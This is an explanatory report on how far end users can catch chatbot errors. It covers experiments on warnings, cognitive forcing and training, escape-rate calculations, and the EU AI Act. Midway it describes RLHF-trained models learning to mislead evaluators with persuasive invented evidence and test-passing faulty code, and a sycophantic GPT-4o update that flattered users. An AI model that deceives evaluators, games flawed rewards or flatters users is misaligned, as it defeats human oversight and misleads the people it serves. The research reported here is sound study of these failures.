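The benefits may also be uneven. People who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong, while others didn't improve significantly. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient alone.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making people answer questions before they judge AI writing. They had 214 people review five drafts and the plans behind them, all written by GPT-4o, with errors planted in three. Before giving their final verdict, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would change if a step were different, some did both exercises, and some did neither.

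People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than those who answered what-if questions, and they didn't reject significantly more sound ones. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted the most faulty drafts, so users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing an aid.

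Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, but its results conflict with the raw data. In the model, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no questions, although that group had the highest raw accuracy. The model also gave higher odds of accurate feedback on the faulty drafts, where raw accuracy was lower. Both reversals would make sense if somebody had coded accuracy backwards. In that case, the questions about assumptions helped more than the raw comparison suggests, but as it stands the experiment is weak evidence for or against them.

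Liao and Sundar's compulsory verification button was a forced pause too, though they tested it only on false answers.

### Training in AI literacy

Training requires the most effort from users, who have to take a course and then remember it at the right moment. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, whose suggestions were sound for some physicians and contained serious planted errors for others. About 70% consulted it. The physicians with the faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

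Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad suggestions. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, or just the same. The trial also can't show whether training makes doctors reject good suggestions.

Only one of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify involved training, and that course taught management consultants how to write prompts. Practice with feedback might be worth trying instead of a lecture, since Shaw and Nave's participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they were paid and saw their results after each puzzle.

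### Why some aids work better than others

Blanchard and colleagues propose that aids work when they make checking easier or point to a specific risk. The earlier example of a three-minute check that catches four in five errors shows why. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the check saves time on average only when an error would waste more than 75 minutes. A general warning that tells users what they already know does not change that threshold.

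Now suppose that highlighting marks 10 answers in every 100, and that four of the five wrong answers are among them. A marked answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worthwhile if an error would waste more than about nine minutes. For an unmarked answer, the threshold is over five and a half hours. A user who checked only the marked answers would do a tenth of the checking and still catch about three of the five errors. If a link instead cuts the time for each check from three minutes to one, checking any answer is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 25 minutes.

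Links, search results, the highlighted car figures and the retrieved paragraphs all fit the proposal well, although the benefit of the retrieved paragraphs was speed. People judged answers about as well with them as with the full article, in roughly 30% less time. People were faster still with the AI explanations but caught far fewer errors. An aid therefore has to make the evidence easier to see, not just make a verdict easier to reach.

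Other results fit this pattern less well. The reminder to verify in Bo and colleagues' experiment seemed to improve people's judgement on logic questions, even though it didn't make checking easier or name a particular risk. Cabrera and colleagues' notes named the risk precisely but helped with only one of six groups of items, the woodpeckers. The notes may have helped there because people could tell the two birds apart without the AI, so they could rely on their own judgement once they stopped trusting it. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong is much less useful to people who have no way to find the right one.

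### Short experiments and long use

Most of these experiments record only whether people followed the answer, so they can't show whether an ineffective warning raised no doubt or raised doubt that people couldn't act on. Kıyak and colleagues' results hint at the second possibility. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those given the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those not given it, though this difference could be due to chance.

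A few researchers have recorded people's intermediate steps. Kim and colleagues tracked clicks on links, and Spatharioti and colleagues counted follow-up questions, so their results reveal more about how an aid works. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, examined whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected AI text when fabrications were present.

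The experiments are also short. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under 10 minutes, Kim and colleagues' in about 15 and Irons and colleagues' in 17. The AI systems in these experiments were wrong 30% to 50% of the time, far more often than most people would expect from a chatbot they use every day. An aid that keeps people alert when every second or third answer is wrong may not work when weeks pass between noticeable errors.

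Few studies follow people for weeks in real use, so the long-term effects are mostly guesswork. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. A nurse who asks ten questions a day would see the same sentence about 200 times in a working month. Links could become more useful to her with time if she gets quicker at finding the relevant line on a page, or less useful if she opens 30, finds that they all support the answer, and stops checking.

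## How much oversight end users can supply

The aids in these experiments help users at different steps in catching an error. A warning may make a user doubt an answer, a link may lead a doubtful user to check it, and a retrieved paragraph may help the check succeed. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps gives a rough estimate of the share of errors that users catch.

### The escape rate

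Let *b* be the share of answers that contain an error, *d* the chance that an error raises doubt, *v* the chance that doubt leads to a check, and *s* the chance that the check finds the error. The share of all answers that contain an error the user doesn't catch is then

escape rate = *b* × (1 − *d* × *v* × *s*).

(Here *s* plays the part that *d* played in the earlier inequality about when a check is worthwhile.)

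Suppose that *b* is 5%, *d* and *v* are both 0.5, and *s* is 0.7. These values are made up. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 contain an error. About 25 of the errors raise doubt, users check 12 or 13 of those, and they find about 9. The other 41 get through, so the escape rate is 4.1%.

Blanchard and colleagues found few studies that measure doubt or checking directly, so the three chances are hard to estimate separately. Their product is easier to estimate because several experiments recorded how often people rejected wrong answers. The last column below applies those rates to the same 50 errors.

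| Setting | Wrong answers rejected | Errors that would escape, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a chatbot (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 40 |
| Puzzles with pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 42% | 29 |
| Details checked against the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 74% | 13 |
| Physics solutions judged by engineering students (Deutsch and Oca) | 92% | 4 |

The illustration is close to the top row. People in the bottom two rows were asked to judge answers, and had either the article in front of them or training in the subject. Most everyday use is probably closer to the top rows.

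These rates are only a rough match for the formula, because people can reject a wrong answer without checking it.

In the illustration, the model's error rate matters most. If the model made 10% fewer errors, 10% fewer would escape. Raising any one of *d*, *v* or *s* by 10% would catch less than one extra error, reducing escapes by only about 2%. Even if users doubted every error, they would catch only 17 or 18 of the 50. Halving the number of escapes without improving the model would require raising all three chances to about 0.84.

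Once users catch more than half of a model's errors, a 10% relative increase in their catch rate stops more errors from getting past them than a 10% cut in the number of errors the model makes. Better checking tools may therefore help a trained reviewer more than a casual user.

### What it would cost to check everything

Checking all 1,000 answers at three minutes each would take 50 hours. With *s* at 0.7, users would find 35 of the 50 errors, spending about 86 minutes per error found. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, they would spend about seven hours per error found.

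Users find errors much faster when they check only answers they doubt. Suppose users in the illustration also doubt one in ten of the right answers and check half of those. They would make about 60 checks in three hours and find 9 errors, or one about every 20 minutes. Checking the other 940 answers would take 47 more hours and find another 26 errors. Few people would do that for ordinary questions, although it might be worthwhile for a set of drug doses.

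Checking every claim would take longer still, because one answer can contain many. People who had the full article in Irons and colleagues' experiment took 46 seconds per correct judgement about a single detail. At that pace, checking ten claims in each of 1,000 answers would take about 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. These participants also had the right article open, while a chatbot's user often has to find it.

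### When errors become rare

A more accurate model lowers *b*, but it may lower *d* and *v* too. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an "accuracy-trust paradox" in which people trust accurate systems more, and those who trust automation more are less likely to notice its failures. The post concludes that more capable systems are harder to supervise.

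When errors are rarer, people can catch a smaller share of them without becoming worse at judging answers. Cara, the best of the three readers in the earlier signal-detection example, has a *d′* of 2. If she wants as many of her verdicts as possible to be right, and one answer in 20 is wrong, she should call an answer false only when the signs are strong, and she will catch 32% of the errors. If one in 100 is wrong, she should be even more reluctant, and she will catch only 10%. If she instead considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should catch 75% of errors in the first case and 44% in the second.

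Experiments on visual search have found a similar pattern. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a chatbot's answer is a different task, though, and the AI systems in the experiments on AI aids were wrong too often to show how attentive people are when errors are rare.

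A better model can let fewer errors through even if users check its work less. In the illustration, users catch so few errors that switching to a model with a 1% error rate would reduce the escape rate from 4.1% to at most 1%, even if they never checked anything again. Complacency does the most harm where people were checking well. A careful pharmacist who catches 90% of the errors has an escape rate of 0.5% with the older model. If she stops checking when she gets the better one, her escape rate doubles to 1%.

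Wider use can also offset a lower error rate. If people ask the better model five times as many questions and check none of its answers, they will miss 50 errors for every 41 they missed before.

### Why the surviving errors look right

Readers remove obvious errors more often than subtle ones. Suppose there are 50 glaring errors and 50 subtle ones, and each reader independently catches 48% of the glaring errors and 25% of the subtle ones, the rates for people who saw no warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. After three readers, about 7 glaring errors and 21 subtle ones remain. Three quarters of the remaining errors are subtle, so a fourth reader who looks for glaring errors will find few.

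Training can have a similar effect before any user sees an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers often use, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. If the judges miss an error, the training can reward it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program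 was correct and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The table shows how often people approved wrong answers and programs before and after RLHF. It covers only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
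| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. The evaluators tried just as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent about nine minutes on each program, slightly longer than on programs written before RLHF.

The wrong answers became more persuasive after RLHF. Before it, the reading model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments could switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other. Afterwards, its evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model also wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed every test the student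 wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program from before RLHF had a mistake that was easier to see, but it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than RLHF in general, caused the problem.

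The models were small and dated from 2023, so the percentages don't measure how often people approve a 2026 chatbot's errors. In the programming experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests instead of using human ratings, because they had noticed that people tended to judge programs with a few such tests. But the reading results show that human approval itself can be a poor training target, and three minutes with the source passage is more scrutiny than many chatbot answers get.

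### User ratings as oversight

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down also supervise the model in a small way, because the developer may train on their ratings. But they can mark down only the errors they notice. In the illustration, at least 41 of the 50 wrong answers could get a thumbs-up.

An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

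OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't reveal that a ChatGPT update was too friendly. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some experts had raised concerns about the chatbot's communication style, but OpenAI had no targeted test for excessive friendliness. It released the update because its evaluations and small user trials looked good.

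This episode was more about flattery than fabrication, but the two overlap when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. The user has little reason to doubt such an answer and may well rate it highly.

Later findings, such as the Oxford Internet Institute's results on warmer chatbots described earlier, support the concern less directly. Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that neither satisfaction nor confidence in an answer is a good enough proxy for appropriate reliance. None of this evidence shows how much of the error in today's models comes from user ratings.

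OpenAI responded in 2025 by planning to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with errors that cause trouble later, such as directions to a restaurant that doesn't exist, but it won't help with errors users never discover.

OpenAI made more promising use of feedback in September 2026, when it ran a test on conversations in which users had flagged errors. The flags showed where errors were likely, but OpenAI didn't measure success by the users' approval.

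### Hours of work and a short summary

An agent may work for several hours and return a half-page summary. If it takes 200 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistake, it will make at least one mistake in 87% of its tasks. If only one mistake in ten leaves any trace in the summary, a user who reads nothing else can catch at most a tenth of the mistakes, however carefully they read.

Reading the whole log could take hours and use up much of the time the agent saved. Sampling is quicker and can expose an agent that keeps making mistakes, but it will usually miss a mistake that happens only once or twice. Suppose a user reads 20 of the 200 steps at random and recognises any mistake among them. The chance of finding at least one is 19% if the log contains two mistakes and 89% if it contains 20.

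Testing the result is often better than reading about how the agent produced it. The earlier experiment with chains of coding requests suggests that someone other than the agent should test early. A user who waits until the end of a long task may find a problem that began ten steps earlier and affects everything after it.

An agent can also ask permission before it does something hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. This limits the damage if the user understands the request. But a user who gets 40 such requests a day may start approving them by habit, and the user can't tell from a request to send an email that a figure in the attachment is wrong.

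These calculations show what limits a supervisor, but they don't measure how well people supervise. Most of the coding-agent experiments described earlier had no one supervising the agents.

### Who the law holds responsible

When nobody catches an error, a court or tribunal may decide who pays for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt sought the difference between the regular fare he paid and the cheaper bereavement fare. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him false information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. The British Columbia tribunal agreed with him on every point.

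Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another, or why the other page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. So Moffatt's failure to check didn't count against him. A lawyer who files an invented ruling is in a different position, because lawyers have a duty to verify what they cite.

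The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a limited guide to disputes about AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and apparently didn't rely on any terms disclaiming liability. A company that could show careful testing might have a better defence. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who analysed the case, later added that the airline had reportedly not used AI to build the chatbot. The decision fits a long line of cases holding companies responsible for what their computers do, but it doesn't settle who is liable when a general-purpose chatbot invents something.

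The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act and delayed some of its main duties.

| Provision | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI | Since 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law |
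| Article 50, transparency | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, mark AI output and label some published text | Since 2 August 2026, but since 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include some used in employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 would almost certainly not cover a nurse asking a general-purpose chatbot for a reference. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

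The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The Effective Altruism Forum post complained that Article 14 didn't acknowledge such problems, but the current text explicitly names automation bias. Still, the weak results of general warnings suggest that awareness of a bias often won't be enough to overcome it.

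*EU AI Act human oversight*, an independent guide, explains that organisations using high-risk systems must also ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. The list doesn't include time, which busy overseers may need most.

Article 4 applies more widely but now requires less. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but needn't guarantee any particular level. The European Union made the change partly to reduce the burden on smaller companies. There is little evidence on whether training helps users catch errors, so it is hard to know how much protection they have lost.

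Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers can learn from the label that a text came from AI, but the article doesn't require the text to be true.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a human reviewer must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the text's substance. An editor who only corrected the spelling in an AI-written article about vaccines would still have to label it. Breaking the transparency rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

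The exemption gives publishers a reason to review AI text properly, but it limits what readers can learn from a missing label. A person may have written the text, an editor may have carefully reviewed AI text, or the publisher may have broken the rule. Personal, non-professional use is outside the Act, so a parent who posts a chatbot's mistake in a group chat does not have to label it.

### Which tasks users can oversee

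How well users can oversee an AI depends on whether they have something to compare its answer with and whether a mistake would be visible. The table sorts common tasks by these two factors. The sorting is a judgement from the evidence, not a tested scale.

| How far users are a check | Typical tasks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A real check | Shortening their own text, running a small program whose correct result they know, working through a problem in a subject they have studied | They can recognise a mistake or make it show itself |
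| A partial check | Summarising a document they have, finding references with working links, planning a trip, building a website they can try out | They can find many mistakes if they look, but omissions and subtle errors may remain |
| Little or no check | Getting specialist advice without a source, judging the security of code they can't read, accepting hours of an agent's work from a summary | They have little reason to doubt the result, or no practical way to test it |

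People don't always question answers most where they can most easily find errors. In the chats Biswas and Lin studied, heavy scrutiny was almost as common in conversations that began with a search for information (12.4%) as in those that began with technical help, although a faulty program can crash and alert the user to an error in a way that a false fact can't. The logs don't show how often scrutiny found an error in either type of conversation.

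The same task can belong in different rows, depending on what the user knows and what evidence they can open. A reference from the chatbot belongs in the bottom row if the nurse has never heard of it, has no link to it and has no time to search for it. It belongs in the middle row if the chatbot gives her a link, and in the top row if she has already read the article.

The rows also don't show how much an error would matter. A user can safely accept an unsupported answer about film trivia, even if they wouldn't catch a mistake in it. If a user can't judge an answer about a child's medicine, a pharmacist or doctor needs to check it before the child takes any.
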